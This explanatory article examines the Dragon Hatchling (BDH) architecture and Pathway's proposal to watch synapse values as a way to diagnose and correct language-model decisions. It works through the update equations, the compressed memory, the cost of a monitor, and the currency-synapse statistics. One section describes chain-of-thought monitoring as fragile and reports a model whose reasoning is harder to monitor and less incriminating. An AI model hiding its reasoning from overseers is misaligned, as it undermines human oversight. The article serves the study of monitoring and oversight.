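# Monitoring synapse activity in real time to diagnose and correct language model decisions

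## The proposal to watch synapses while a language model decides

Dragon Hatchling (BDH) is a language-model architecture that the AI company Pathway published in September 2025. The model keeps its short-term memory in the strengths of connections between artificial neurons. Pathway calls these connections synapses, and they change while the model reads. Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026), a chapter of an online explainer, suggests that a person could watch the synapses while the model runs, see which concepts are active as it decides something, find out why it behaves unexpectedly, and step in.

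Most language models in use today are Transformers, an older design without such synapses. Researchers have tried for years to read, explain and correct what happens inside Transformers, and Pathway's idea is a new approach to the same problem.

### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes a Transformer as looking at the whole prompt and then repeatedly predicting the next word of its reply. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and uses these to pick a token. After "The committee approved the", it might give "budget" a probability of 0.3 and "report" a probability of 0.2. It then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats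 the process.

A language model produces refusals, medical suggestions and lines of computer code in the same way, which makes the word "decision" ambiguous. A decision can be a single token ("yes" where "no" was possible) or span several sentences. Anyone monitoring a decision has to specify which tokens belong to it.

Between the input and the scores lie layers of arithmetic. At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, its activity vector. The numbers are activations, and a neuron is one coordinate of the list, so that each neuron has a single activation for each token. In a simple layer, the activation yᵢ of neuron i comes from the incoming activations xⱼ by the rule

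yᵢ = max(0, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ).

The numbers wᵢⱼ are weights. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed, whereas the activations are new for every token.

Besides its weights, a model needs a state, which changes as the model runs and carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BDH, compares the weights to a program's code and the state to the values of its variables. A Transformer's state is a list of entries for the tokens it has already processed, so it grows with the text (Pathway, *Why search for a brain-inspired network?*, 2026). BDH instead keeps a table of fixed size and overwrites it as it goes.

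A programmer who wants to know why a program has just done something odd will look at the variables as well as the code, because the code is the same when the program works correctly. Monitoring a language model during a run likewise means looking at its activations and state.

### Why a neuron is hard to read

An obvious plan would be to label each neuron with the concept it responds to, such as "a currency is mentioned" or "the writer is angry", and read the labels of the active neurons whenever the model runs. A "concept" here is a property of a text that a person can recognise and name. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and not to unrelated ones.

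The plan mostly fails in an ordinary Transformer because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Training rewards good predictions, whether or not each neuron represents a single concept. A model that has to track more concepts than it has neurons can predict well by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap.

For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons and the text contains three concepts. Mentions of currency produce the activations (1, 0), mentions of parliament produce (0, 1), and Korean text produces (0.7, 0.7). An activation of 0.7 in the first neuron may come from Korean text or from a weak hint of currency. Looking at both neurons does not resolve the ambiguity, because currency and parliament together, each at strength 0.7, also produce (0.7, 0.7). This overlap does little harm to the model's predictions if the concepts seldom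 occur together, but it makes the neurons very hard for a person to interpret one by one.

Pathway hopes that synapses are easier to read than this. A synapse in BDH is a pair of neurons whose changing strength, the synapse value σ(i,j), records how often the two have fired in succession in the current text. A pair can be more selective than either of its members. If two neurons each fired independently on 5 tokens in 100, both would fire on about 1 token in 400. Real neurons are not independent, and the pairs worth watching are those that fire together more often than chance would predict. Still, the arithmetic suggests why a model in which few neurons fire at once might have connections with narrow meanings. Kosowski and colleagues found a few, including a "currency synapse" whose value rises when a text names a currency.

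### Why people want more than the model's written reasoning

Reading what a model writes is an easier way to learn what it is doing. Many current models produce a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. A person or a second model can read this passage as it appears, without any knowledge of neurons, and stop the run if it contains a plan to cheat.

The weakness of the method is that a chain of thought is itself output, produced token by token, and much of the model's computation never appears in it. Pathway calls this a bottleneck because a Transformer can use billions of operations on a step but must then reduce the result to one token. What a model writes may also be a poor account of why it reached its answer. In a mid-2025 paper, several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called the monitoring of chains of thought valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo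 later reported.

Events since then have borne out the second adjective. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to include incriminating information. Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass activity through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until models reasoned in steps that no human could read.

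Pathway itself is moving in that direction. Its follow-up system BDH-CQ, from August 2026, solves visual puzzles by repeatedly updating a hidden state before it decodes an answer, and Pathway presents the absence of long written reasoning as an advantage. The version Pathway evaluated has 150 million parameters (weights) and solved 29.5% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, within two attempts. Outside auditors reproduced the score without access to the weights. This kind of audit checks the answers but cannot show how the system reached them, and BDH-CQ has no chain of thought to consult instead. A company that builds such models has good reason to want another way to inspect their reasoning, but that is not evidence that monitoring synapses would provide one.

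### What Pathway proposed, and when

Pathway is a start-up with Polish and American roots, according to The Decoder's *A new language model design*. Radical Data Science's *Pathway Launches a New “Post-Transformer” Architecture* (2025) still described it as a data company when BDH reached the press on 1 October 2025. Everyone who wrote the BDH paper works at Pathway. They report that BDH models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters rivalled Transformers of the same size, based on OpenAI's old GPT-2 design, at language and translation tasks. The largest commercial models have hundreds of times as many parameters.

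The paper presents interpretability as a central selling point of BDH. It describes the model as "designed for interpretability" and extends this claim to the model's state, whereas most earlier work had looked at neurons and weights. Its summary of the experiments is more cautious. It reports that the state settles on the same synapses across multiple prompts, so for "some basic features" one can interpret the state by reading a single synapse. The other findings in the summary concern how performance grows with size, the network structure that emerges in training, and the small share of neurons that fire at any time. None of them involves tracing a mistake to a synapse or correcting one.

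The proposal to monitor synapses came almost a year later, in the third chapter of the explainer, dated 7 August 2026. It is one sentence long and directly follows the description of the currency synapse. Pathway writes that users who follow the synapse values as the model runs "may be able to" see which concepts and associations are strongest while it decides, diagnose unexpected behaviour, and intervene more precisely when the model starts to go in an unsafe or unhelpful direction.

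"May be able to" expresses an expectation, and the chapter gives no results to confirm it. It reports no test in which a user diagnosed anything from synapse values or changed a value to improve the model's behaviour. It also doesn't describe a tool for doing this or say how many synapses a user would have to watch. A few lines earlier, the chapter makes the much bolder claim that individual synapses encode concepts, "making interpretability inherent". It offers a very small p-value as proof, but the test covered a single synapse and 100 sentences. In the introduction to the series, Pathway goes further and states as fact that BDH makes internal representations "predictable, controllable, and robust over time". The closing chapter does not include monitoring in its list of what BDH establishes, but someone reading the explainer as a whole could easily think Pathway has already shown that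 monitoring works.

Pathway's *The Equations of Reasoning* (2026), a companion essay published the day before, proposes a related but separate safeguard. It suggests deriving from the model's equations when errors would grow or memories would come to dominate, then allowing deployment only where such quantities stay within bounds. That would give a guarantee in advance, whereas watching synapses is a check during the run for cases that no guarantee covers. Monitoring could succeed or fail regardless of whether the mathematical programme works.

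### Reading, diagnosing and intervening

Pathway's sentence combines three claims that need separate evidence: that a user can identify which concept is present from a synapse value, that this reading explains the decision, and that changing the value corrects the behaviour.

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a BDH model to sort customer letters into "urgent" and "routine". The model marks a harmless question about exchange rates as urgent, and an employee watching the synapses sees that the currency synapse has a high value.

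This reading is correct, since the letter does mention currencies. To rely on such readings, the bank would need to know how often the synapse stays low when a letter mentions a currency and how often it rises when none does, on letters unlike those Pathway used to find it. It would also need to know which text a value refers to. Pathway says that the currency synapse "remembers for a long time", so a high value at the moment of decision may come from something many sentences earlier. Finally, the bank would need labels for the other synapses. Kosowski and colleagues started with a concept and searched for synapses that separated sentences containing it from sentences that did not. An employee facing an unexpected decision would instead start with an active synapse and have to find out what it stands for.

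Even if all the readings are accurate, the employee still does not know why the model chose "urgent". Most letters to a bank mention money, including those the model correctly marks as routine, so the currency synapse will be high for those too. The model may have reacted to an exclamation mark instead. To explain the decision, she would have to show that it depended on the synapse, for instance that the model would have answered "routine" if the synapse's value had been lower and everything else the same. The BDH paper notes a related limit, that interpretable AI gives an approximate understanding of what a model is doing now without necessarily telling us where its actions will lead. The paper is concerned with predicting a model's actions and the employee with finding the cause of one, but a description of the model's current state is not enough for either.

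Intervening requires further checks. The employee lowers the currency synapse and the label changes to "routine". This is encouraging, but the change may have made the model worse at reading anything about money, in which case it will miss the urgent letter from a customer whose foreign transfer has gone to a thief. She would have to check that urgent letters are still labelled urgent, and that the correction lasts when the next sentence names a currency and the synapse starts to grow again. She could also test whether a plain instruction in the prompt would have worked as well.

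Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next. A monitor can reliably detect a problem without revealing its cause, and a developer can sometimes push a model towards better answers without knowing why the push works. Pathway's published synapse experiments deal with reading. The case for diagnosing and intervening rests so far on the argument that synapses are explicit and local, and so should be easy to trace and adjust. But BDH-GPU, the version of BDH that Pathway actually trains, stores a smaller, compressed table instead of the full set of synapse values, so the currency synapse is not a number in memory that a user could simply turn down.

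## How BDH forms, stores and exposes a synapse

BDH-GPU does not store synapse values, so reading one requires calculating it from the neurons' past activity. This is easy for one synapse but takes a great deal of computation for all of them, and the result matches the running model only approximately.

### Connections that change during a text

Besides its trained weights, a network can have a second set of connection strengths that change with every input. Kosowski and colleagues trace this idea to work on "fast weights" by Hinton and Plaut in 1987 and by Schmidhuber in 1993. Storing memory in connections gives a network more capacity. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM use neuron activations as memory, so n neurons can store about n numbers, while the connections between them can store n². With 1,000 neurons, that is a million numbers instead of a thousand.

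Fast weights need a rule for changing without a training signal. BDH uses a version of the rule from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 book, which Pathway sums up as "neurons that fire together, wire together". If neuron i fires with strength y(i) and neuron j then fires with strength x(j), the synapse value σ(i,j) grows by the product y(i)x(j). If either neuron is silent, the synapse does not grow. A synapse grows when its neurons fire in the right order, even if the first did not cause the second to fire.

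One can arrive at the same table by starting from the attention mechanism of a Transformer, as Pathway's *From attention to synapses* (2026) does. A Transformer stores two vectors for each earlier token τ, a key and a value v_τ. For the current token it computes a query, compares the query with every key, and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. Pathway uses a single vector x as both key and query, compares two such vectors by their dot product (multiply matching entries, then add), and drops the averaging. The output becomes

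Σ_τ v_τ (x_τ · x) = (Σ_τ v_τ x_τᵀ) x.

The bracket on the right does not involve the current token, so the model can keep it as a running total and discard the individual tokens. If every value vector has one entry per neuron, the bracket is a table, σ, with one row and one column for each neuron. Pathway warns that the same change would reduce a model's capacity if its vectors were short. BDH relies on very long vectors with few active entries.

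### One token, step by step

BDH passes each token through several layers. The model in which Kosowski and colleagues found the currency synapse has eight. In every layer a neuron has two activations, x and y, and neither can be negative. With x′ and y′ for the activations from the layer below, the model computes

x = x′ + max(0, Gₓ y′)

y = max(0, G_y σ x) ⊙ x

σ ← (σ + y′ xᵀ) U.

Gₓ and G_y are tables of trained weights, some positive and some negative. The first line sends the activity y′ through the connections in Gₓ, replaces negative totals with zero and adds the result to x′. So within one token, a neuron's x never falls from one layer to the next.

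The second line reads the memory. The product σx gives each neuron i the amount Σⱼ σ(i,j) x(j), so a synapse contributes only if its neuron j is active now. The model then applies G_y, sets negative totals to zero, and multiplies the result by x, neuron by neuron (the symbol ⊙), so a neuron that is silent in x is also silent in y.

The third line is the Hebbian update for all pairs at once. The entry of y′xᵀ in row i and column j is y′(i)x(j), which the model adds to σ(i,j). U then ages the whole table by one token. In the most general version of BDH, a fixed mask determines which pairs of neurons have a synapse, but in BDH-GPU every pair has one.

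The two neurons of a synapse fire in successive layers while the model processes a single token. For the currency synapse, neuron i fires in y at layer 4 and neuron j fires in x at layer 5. All layers share the same trained weights, but each has its own table σ, so the same two neurons have eight synapse values in an eight-layer model. A label such as "currency" therefore applies to a pair of neurons in a particular layer.

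σ(i,j) and σ(j,i) are different synapses. For σ(i,j), neuron i fires in y and neuron j fires in x. When j becomes active again, the synapse passes activity back to i. The paper's table of local rules swaps the two indices in one of these steps, but its matrix equations and code use the order given here.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose neurons i and j fire when the text names a currency, each word is one token, and U simply multiplies every synapse value by 0.9. The model reads "dollar fell against the pound".

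| Token | y′(i) | x(j) | σ(i,j) when the model reads it | σ(i,j) after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dollar | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.648 |
| fell | 0 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.583 |
| against | 0 | 0 | 0.583 | 0.525 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.472 |
| pound | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.472 | 0.875 |

At "dollar" the product is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and damping reduces it to 0.648. The model reads σ before updating it, so this value can affect y only from the next token onwards. Kosowski and colleagues say they chose this order deliberately. A monitor that shows the updated table at "dollar" is therefore one token ahead of the table that layer has used.

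At "fell", "against" and "the", the synapse value is well above zero but has no effect because neuron j does not fire. At "pound", j fires with strength 1.0 and neuron i receives 0.472 from this synapse. Suppose G_y connects neuron i to another neuron, k, with weight 2, and k's other inputs add up to −0.5. The total is 2 × 0.472 − 0.5 = 0.444, and if x(k) is 0.4, then y(k) is about 0.18. Without the earlier "dollar", the total would have been −0.5 and y(k) would have been zero, so the memory of "dollar" has changed how the model processes "pound". If x(k) had been zero, y(k) would have been zero whatever the synapse value was.

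Synapse values alone show whether a synapse stores something, but not whether it is affecting the current computation. A monitor could show both by reporting σ(i,j)x(j) next to σ(i,j), with almost no extra computation.

According to the paper, a synapse value is a bias towards considering a connection between two neurons in later steps. It is not true or false, so a reading of 0.648 does not mean that the text is 65% likely to be about money.

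### Fading and rotation

If no other currency followed "dollar", the synapse in the example would fall below 0.1 after nineteen tokens. The model in the synapse experiments reads text one byte at a time, which for English means one letter, so nineteen tokens is three or four words. To keep half of a value after 100 letters, a model would need a damping factor of about 0.993. Kosowski and colleagues report that some damping is necessary in long texts because noise from old context otherwise overwhelms the model.

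U can also rotate the memory, a technique many Transformers use to represent the distance between tokens. It groups the neurons in pairs, say j and j*, and treats σ(i,j) and σ(i,j*) as the two coordinates of an arrow. At every token the arrow turns by a fixed angle, which is large for some pairs and small for others. In another invented example, the arrow starts at (0.72, 0) and turns by 30 degrees per token, with no damping, so σ(i,j) goes from 0.72 to 0.62, 0.36, 0 and −0.36. The arrow keeps its length, so the memory has not faded, but a different combination of later activity in j and j* now retrieves it.

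This complicates monitoring a single synapse, because its value can fall to zero or turn negative without any forgetting. The trained model does produce negative values through rotation. Kosowski and colleagues filtered them out before analysing the table as a network, and set a small threshold for the remaining values. That is reasonable for drawing a graph, but a live monitor with the same filter would show a rotating synapse switching off and on again while nothing in the text had changed. Plotting the length of the arrow would avoid this, although two mentions of a currency could still partly cancel each other out at certain distances apart.

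In its explainer, Pathway transposes the table and applies U only to the new entry, writing the update as σ ← σ + U(new entry). Taken literally, this would damp "dollar" once and leave it at 0.648 for the rest of the text. The paper instead applies U to the whole table at every token, which fits Pathway's own description of U as an operator that moves the memory forward by one step. A monitor should use the paper's equation.

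### The compressed table

The model in the synapse experiments has 49,152 neurons. A complete table of synapses would need 49,152², or about 2.4 billion, numbers in each layer, and the model would have to keep them up to date as it read every letter. BDH-GPU avoids this with a trained table E that has d = 256 rows and one column per neuron. Multiplying by E turns a vector with 49,152 entries into one with 256. Two further trained tables, Dₓ and D_y, expand it again, so that

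Gₓ = DₓE and G_y = D_yE.

The line for y then contains the product D_yEσx. If the model stores ρ = Eσ, it can compute this product as D_yρx, without σ. It can also update ρ directly by adding (Ey′)xᵀ where BDH would add y′xᵀ. Each neuron has 256 numbers per layer in ρ, whereas it would have 49,152 in σ.

Kosowski and colleagues chose this design to suit today's hardware. They report that being able to train BDH-GPU on graphics processors made experiments 100 to 100,000 times more cost- and time-effective than with designs they could train only on ordinary processors.

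The drawback is that the model's memory no longer holds individual synapses. The paper is inconsistent about this. Its equations support the introduction, which says that BDH-GPU keeps its state in short vectors "at neurons, not at connections (synapses) of the system". The conclusion, under the heading of explainability, says instead that elements of this state are "directly localized at neuron pairs".

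Pathway says that the underlying connectivity of BDH-GPU "can be reconstructed and studied", and shows a graph of 8,192 neurons with 46,820 strong connections. This is correct for the trained weights, since anyone who has E and Dₓ can multiply them to obtain Gₓ. But nobody can recover the synapse table σ from ρ alone, because multiplying by E discards information.

Different synapse tables σ can produce the same ρ. For example, if σ has one row for a neuron that responds to currencies and one for a neuron that responds to football, and E adds the rows together, then a column containing (0.648, 0) and a column containing (0, 0.648) both give 0.648 in ρ. In the real model, each column of ρ provides 256 equations for 49,152 unknown synapse values, so the values can change in at least 48,896 independent directions without affecting ρ. The ambiguity is smaller in practice, since many synapse values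 are zero and, without rotation, none can be negative. But processing a text of a few thousand letters updates the table thousands of times, and nothing in the paper suggests that these restrictions single out one table.

To obtain σ, Kosowski and colleagues instead go back to the activations and add up all past updates:

σ = Σ_τ y′_τ x_τᵀ Uᵗ⁻ᵗᵃᵘ, written more simply as the sum over all earlier tokens of (y′ at that token) × (x at that token), aged by one factor of U for every token since.

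The exponent, t minus τ, counts the tokens between the update and the present. For the invented "dollar", the formula gives 0.72 × 0.9 one token later and 0.72 × 0.9² two tokens later, as in the table above. Kosowski and colleagues searched this recovered table for the currency synapse. In a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, they say they plan to release notebooks with the synapse experiments.

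A monitor therefore has to run from the start of a text. A user who saves ρ partway through cannot work out the synapse values without the earlier activations or a rerun of the text.

If two texts leave the same ρ in every layer but different synapse tables, with the currency synapse at 0.648 in one and at zero in the other, BDH-GPU will continue identically from both when given the same next tokens, because it uses only ρ. The synapse value correctly records which neurons fired, but a difference in that value may have no effect on the model's output. A user who wants to change a synapse therefore has to change ρ, which many synapses share.

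Kosowski and colleagues prove that, without layer normalisation, a BDH graph with relatively few explicit synapses can do the same work as the compressed table. Their construction sends all memory through 2d = 512 chosen neurons, which replace the 256 compressed coordinates. The model in the experiments would need about 25 million explicit synapses per layer. A user could read each of them directly, but they would hold the compressed coordinates, and the proof gives no reason to expect a currency synapse among them.

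### What layer normalisation changes

Even a complete record of activations does not reproduce the memory of BDH-GPU exactly. The model uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(z) = (z − mean of z) / (standard deviation of z).

With this step included, the equations of BDH-GPU are

x = x′ + max(0, Dₓ LN(Ey′))

y = max(0, D_y LN(ρx)) ⊙ x

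ρ ← (ρ + LN(Ey′) xᵀ) U.

The recovered σ uses y′ before normalisation, whereas the model stores LN(Ey′). Suppose the same neurons fire at "euro" as at "dollar", but every entry of y′ is half as large. The recovered synapse then grows by 0.36 at "euro" instead of 0.72. The normalised vector is the same in both cases, so the model adds the same amount to ρ. A monitor would therefore show "euro" as a weaker mention than "dollar", although the model stored both with equal strength.

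Normalisation also affects reading. If every entry of ρ doubled, LN(ρx) would stay the same, and so would y. A memory's influence depends on its size relative to the others that the model retrieves at the same time. In the invented example, the decline from 0.648 to 0.472 would make no difference if all other entries declined at the same rate. "Dollar" loses influence because newer tokens add entries that have not yet faded. An alarm that goes off whenever a synapse passes 0.5 would thus go off even when that synapse has little effect on the output.

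The published code departs further from the recovered table. In it, the model stores a normalised sum of LN(Ey′) and the corresponding vector from the layer below, and this chain goes back to the token's own representation. Part of what enters ρ therefore comes from the token and lower layers without passing through the synapse's y′. Kosowski and colleagues say that the placement of these steps is flexible and that the code listing is enough to reproduce their results.

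"The Dragon Hatchling" describes BDH and BDH-GPU as formally equivalent "up to placement of Layer Norms" but does not measure how much the difference affects synapse values. Models generally fail to train without any normalisation, so it can't simply be left out. A monitor could divide each update by the standard deviation that the model used for that token, which would correct the scale but not the subtracted mean or the contributions from lower layers. Multiplying the recovered σ by E and comparing the result with the ρ in memory would measure the difference directly. A close match would be good evidence that the recovered table describes what the model has stored. A poor match would weaken any claim to be reading the model's memory, although the currency synapse could still rise at the right words and so be useful for detecting currencies.

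### What a monitor would cost

The model in the synapse experiments divides its neurons into four heads of 12,288 neurons each and retrieves memories separately for each head. Kosowski and colleagues recovered the synapse table for one head in one layer. That table has 12,288² entries, or about 151 million. Across all four heads and eight layers, the model has about 4.8 billion entries.

The model has about 38 million trained parameters, or one for roughly every 128 synapses. E, Dₓ and D_y each have 49,152 × 256 entries, 37.7 million in total, and the tables for reading and producing tokens account for the rest.

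| Quantity in this model | Count |
|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 38 million |
| Numbers in ρ, all layers | 101 million |
| Synapses within heads, all layers | 4.8 billion |
| Synapses including pairs across heads, all layers | 19 billion |
| Values of x and y for one token, all layers | 0.8 million |
| Numbers needed to follow one synapse | 1, or 2 with rotation |

The count is 19 billion because, in the published code, E combines the activity of all four heads, so a neuron in one head can form a synapse with a neuron in another. The lower figure covers only the kind of table that Kosowski and colleagues searched.

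At two bytes per number, the 4.8 billion values would take up 9.7 gigabytes, compared with 0.2 gigabytes for ρ. A large graphics processor could hold that, but it is far out of proportion for a model whose parameters fit into 76 megabytes. Storing a full history of a 1,000-character letter, with one snapshot per character, would take 9.7 terabytes. The ratio of synapses to parameters also rises as the model grows, because doubling the number of neurons doubles the parameters but quadruples the synapses.

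Following a chosen synapse is cheap. The monitor keeps one number s and updates it at every token by the rule

s ← 0.9 × (s + y′(i)x(j)),

with the model's actual damping in place of 0.9. If the model rotates its memory, the monitor keeps a second number for the partner neuron j* and turns the two together. It needs no table and no access to ρ, only three activations that the model has already computed. A list of 1,000 synapses takes 2,000 numbers and a few thousand multiplications per token, while a simple implementation of the model performs around 300 million with its weights. Whoever runs the monitor does need access to the model's internal activity, which a customer who only sends prompts to a company's server does not have.

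Saving the activations is a compromise between the two. Recording x and y for all neurons and layers takes about 0.8 million numbers per token, or fewer if the monitor skips the zeros. This record is smaller than a single full synapse table for texts of up to 6,144 tokens, and a user can calculate the history of any synapse from it afterwards. It would suit an investigation after something has gone wrong, when it is clearer what to look for. A user with no particular synapse in mind would still have to search billions of pairs.

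Sparse activity reduces that work somewhat. About 5% of neurons are active in y at a given token, so at most about 5% of the synapses can grow, which is still some 240 million in this model. A program looking for new entries could skip the rest. Kosowski and colleagues estimate that a synapse goes at least 20 tokens, on average, between updates that can make it grow. But the strongest synapse at the moment of a decision may have last been updated long before, so to find it, a program must also keep track of the old values.

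To find the most active synapses in the whole model during a decision, as Pathway proposes, a monitor has to compare billions of values. A monitor that follows a short list can only identify the most active synapse on that list. An employee at the bank who follows 1,000 labelled synapses would see the currency synapse rise at "dollar", with almost no extra computation. But if the model marked the letter as urgent because of a synapse outside the list, her screen would not show it.

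## Experiments on concept synapses and neuron activity

A short list of labelled synapses helps the bank's employee only if the labels are right. Kosowski and colleagues labelled two synapses, one for currencies and one for countries, and tested the currency label on 100 sentences, where it did well. But the test provides little evidence about the model's other 4.8 billion synapses, or about what else the currency synapse might respond to. In a second experiment, with a different model, they found that fewer neurons fire when the text becomes predictable.

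### How Pathway found the two synapses

Kosowski and colleagues trained the model on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that pairs each sentence with its translation. They used English with Spanish, Portuguese and French, and turned each language pair into a long stream of text. Each sentence appears in one language and then in the other, with a marker before each version to identify the language. The order of the two languages is random. The model's only task is to predict the next byte, but it can't predict the second version well without translating the first, so it learns both to write and to translate.

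Training covered 1.9 billion bytes, about one pass through the data, in stretches of 2,048 characters. The model kept its memory from one stretch to the next. Neighbouring sentences usually come from the same debate, so information about what a speaker had been discussing could be useful later.

This training makes the synapses that Pathway found more likely to form. The paper notes that the names of currencies and countries are frequent in the transcripts, so the model trains on many examples of both. Translation also rewards a model for treating "livre sterling" and "British Pound" alike. A model trained on text that rarely mentions currencies might have no currency synapse, and this model might likewise lack a synapse for a concept that a monitor needs to track but that is seldom discussed in parliament.

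After training, Kosowski and colleagues recovered the synapse table σ for one of the four heads at layer 5. They first treated it as a network and counted each neuron's strong synapses. Most neurons had few, and a small number had very many. This structure encouraged them to search the table for synapses that separate sentences with a given concept from contrast sentences.

The paper says the search identified "a few" of about 151 million candidate synapses, and it presents two. It doesn't say how many sentences the search used or how many concepts it found no synapse for. The number of failures matters a great deal for monitoring, because two successes in two attempts would suggest that many concepts have a synapse of their own, while two in fifty would suggest that most don't.

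### One synapse, several languages

Kosowski and colleagues illustrate the two synapses with a few sentences. One mentions Belgium's prime minister, the Japanese yen, the Canadian dollar and the euro. Another is about the US dollar rising against the British pound. They give it to the model in English followed by French, and in French, Spanish and Portuguese followed by English. The synapse values jump just after the relevant words, and the same currency synapse rises in both French and English.

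The pound is the most convincing case because "Livre sterling" and "British Pound" are spelled very differently. The model reads one byte at a time, so a synapse whose activity rises for both can't depend on a particular spelling. "Dollar" is weaker evidence because the word is spelled the same in French and almost the same in Spanish and Portuguese.

The examples are less useful for telling the two synapses apart, because the English sentences pair almost every currency with a country, as in "the US dollar" and "the British pound". Only "Belgium" and "euro" appear unpaired. According to Pathway, the currency synapse tracks the dollar as money, not the country that issues it. One could check this by comparing many sentences like "The US has objected" with many like "The dollar has risen", but the paper doesn't do so. It also doesn't report a statistical test of the country synapse, whose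 label is based only on the examples.

Kosowski and colleagues note that synapse changes tend to be small while the model processes the translation of a sentence it has just read. When "pound" follows "livre sterling", for example, the currency synapse may hardly change, though its value can still be high from the first mention. A monitor that counted mentions of a concept by counting jumps in the synapse's value would then miss the second mention.

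### The test on 100 sentences

To check the currency synapse, Kosowski and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mention no currency. They compared the synapse values for the two groups with a one-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the values. The test pairs every currency sentence with every politics sentence and counts the pairs in which the currency sentence has the higher value, with ties counting as half.

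Suppose there were only three sentences in each group, with values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 for currencies and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for politics. That gives nine pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence. The currency sentence has the higher value in every pair except one (0.3 against 0.5), so U is 8.

With 50 sentences in each group there are 2,500 pairs, and the currency synapse reached U = 2368. Dividing one by the other gives

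2368 / 2500 = 0.947.

So if one sentence is drawn at random from each group, the currency sentence has a 94.7% chance of having the higher synapse value. The chance would be 50% for a synapse unrelated to the difference between the groups. By a standard approximation, the small samples make the 94.7% figure uncertain by 4 or 5 percentage points in either direction.

Kosowski and colleagues also report a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86. This measure is the share of pairs in the expected order minus the share in the reverse order, and the standard formula is

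r = 2U / (n₁n₂) − 1 = 2 × 2368 / 2500 − 1 = 0.89,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. A correlation of 0.86 would correspond to a U of 2325. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is too small to change the conclusion. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹⁴, does agree with 2368. If the synapse were unrelated to the groups, U would average 1,250 with a standard deviation of about 145, and 2368 is 7.7 standard deviations above that average.

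The 94.7% is the share of pairs in which the currency sentence scored above the politics sentence, not the accuracy of a currency alarm. An alarm needs a threshold, and the paper reports neither a threshold nor the individual values. Very different sets of scores could put 132 pairs in the wrong order and give U = 2368. For example, three currency sentences could each score below 44 of the politics sentences, while the other 47 score above all of them. An alarm could then catch 47 of the 50 currency sentences with no false alarms. Alternatively, three politics sentences could each score above 44 of the currency sentences, while the other 47 score below all of them. An alarm that ignored those three would then catch only 6 of the 50 currency sentences, and one that caught all 50 would also go off for the three. The difference would matter a lot to the bank, especially with thousands of letters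 a day.

The paper also does not specify which synapse value represents a sentence. The synapse is updated after every byte, so it could be the last value, the highest or the average. If it is the last, the response to a currency mentioned at the end of a sentence has had less time to fade than the response to one at the beginning. Monitoring requires knowing how well the synapse separates texts at the moment of a decision.

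### What the p-value leaves open

Pathway describes monosemanticity in BDH as "statistically verified" and gives the p-value as evidence. But a p-value only measures how often a result this extreme would occur if the synapse were unrelated to the difference between the two groups. It depends on the number of sentences as well as on the quality of the synapse. A synapse that put only 60% of pairs in the right order, which nobody would call monosemantic, would also reach a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴ if the test had 1,000 sentences in each group.

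The currency synapse responds to something that differs between the two groups of sentences, and luck is not a plausible explanation for the result. Anyone who searches 151 million synapses will find some that separate the groups by luck. At a p-value of 0.01, about 1.5 million unrelated synapses would pass, but at 10⁻¹⁴ the expected number is about 0.0000015. That is low enough to rule out luck as a plausible explanation even if the search had used the same 100 sentences, and Kosowski and colleagues describe the ChatGPT sentences as a way to confirm synapses they had already found.

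The result may not be specific to currencies. A text about the euro is likely to contain other words that a text about an election doesn't, such as "inflation", "central bank" and "exchange rate". The experiment used only one contrast topic, so several kinds of synapse could have produced the same result.

| What the synapse might respond to | Would it pass the test? | A sentence that would reveal it |
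|---|---|---|
| Currency names | Yes | None needed |
| Money and economics in general | Yes, unless many of the politics sentences discuss economics | "The committee cut farm subsidies." |
| Figures and percentages | Possibly, if the currency sentences contain more of them | "Turnout rose by four per cent." |
| Currencies and also fishing | Yes, unless the politics sentences mention fishing | "The trawlers came back with less cod." |

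The synapse in the last row would detect currencies well in this test, but it would not be monosemantic, because it responds to two unrelated concepts. Ruling out a second concept requires a much wider range of text. For example, Kosowski and colleagues could run the model over a large part of Europarl, collect the places where the synapse grows most, and have people judge how many of them concern currencies. This would also show which mistakes to expect from a monitor.

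The contrast topic was not especially easy, though. Sentences about European politics presumably contain the word "European", which begins with "Euro". Because the model reads letter by letter, a synapse that simply reacted to those four letters would probably have done worse.

Kosowski and colleagues don't report how well either neuron alone would have separated the 100 sentences, so it is unclear whether the synapse is any better than the two neurons it connects. They do show the activity of both neurons next to the growth of the synapse for an example text. If one neuron reached 94% by itself, a monitor could track this head's 12,288 neurons per layer and ignore the 151 million synapses. The case for monitoring synapses would be much stronger if each neuron reached only 70%. The comparison needs no new data, only the activations for the same sentences.

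There is also no reason to think that the model has only one currency synapse. The Hebbian update applies to every pair of active neurons, so groups of synapses grow together. If 5% of the neurons in one head (about 614) fire in y, and only 100 fire in x, some 61,000 synapses would grow on a single letter of "dollar". Some of them probably grow for most other currencies too, and others probably grow because the word is a noun or follows "US". The search picked out one entry that separated the sentences well. An employee watching the whole table would see tens of thousands of synapses rise together, many of which may not be worth labeling.

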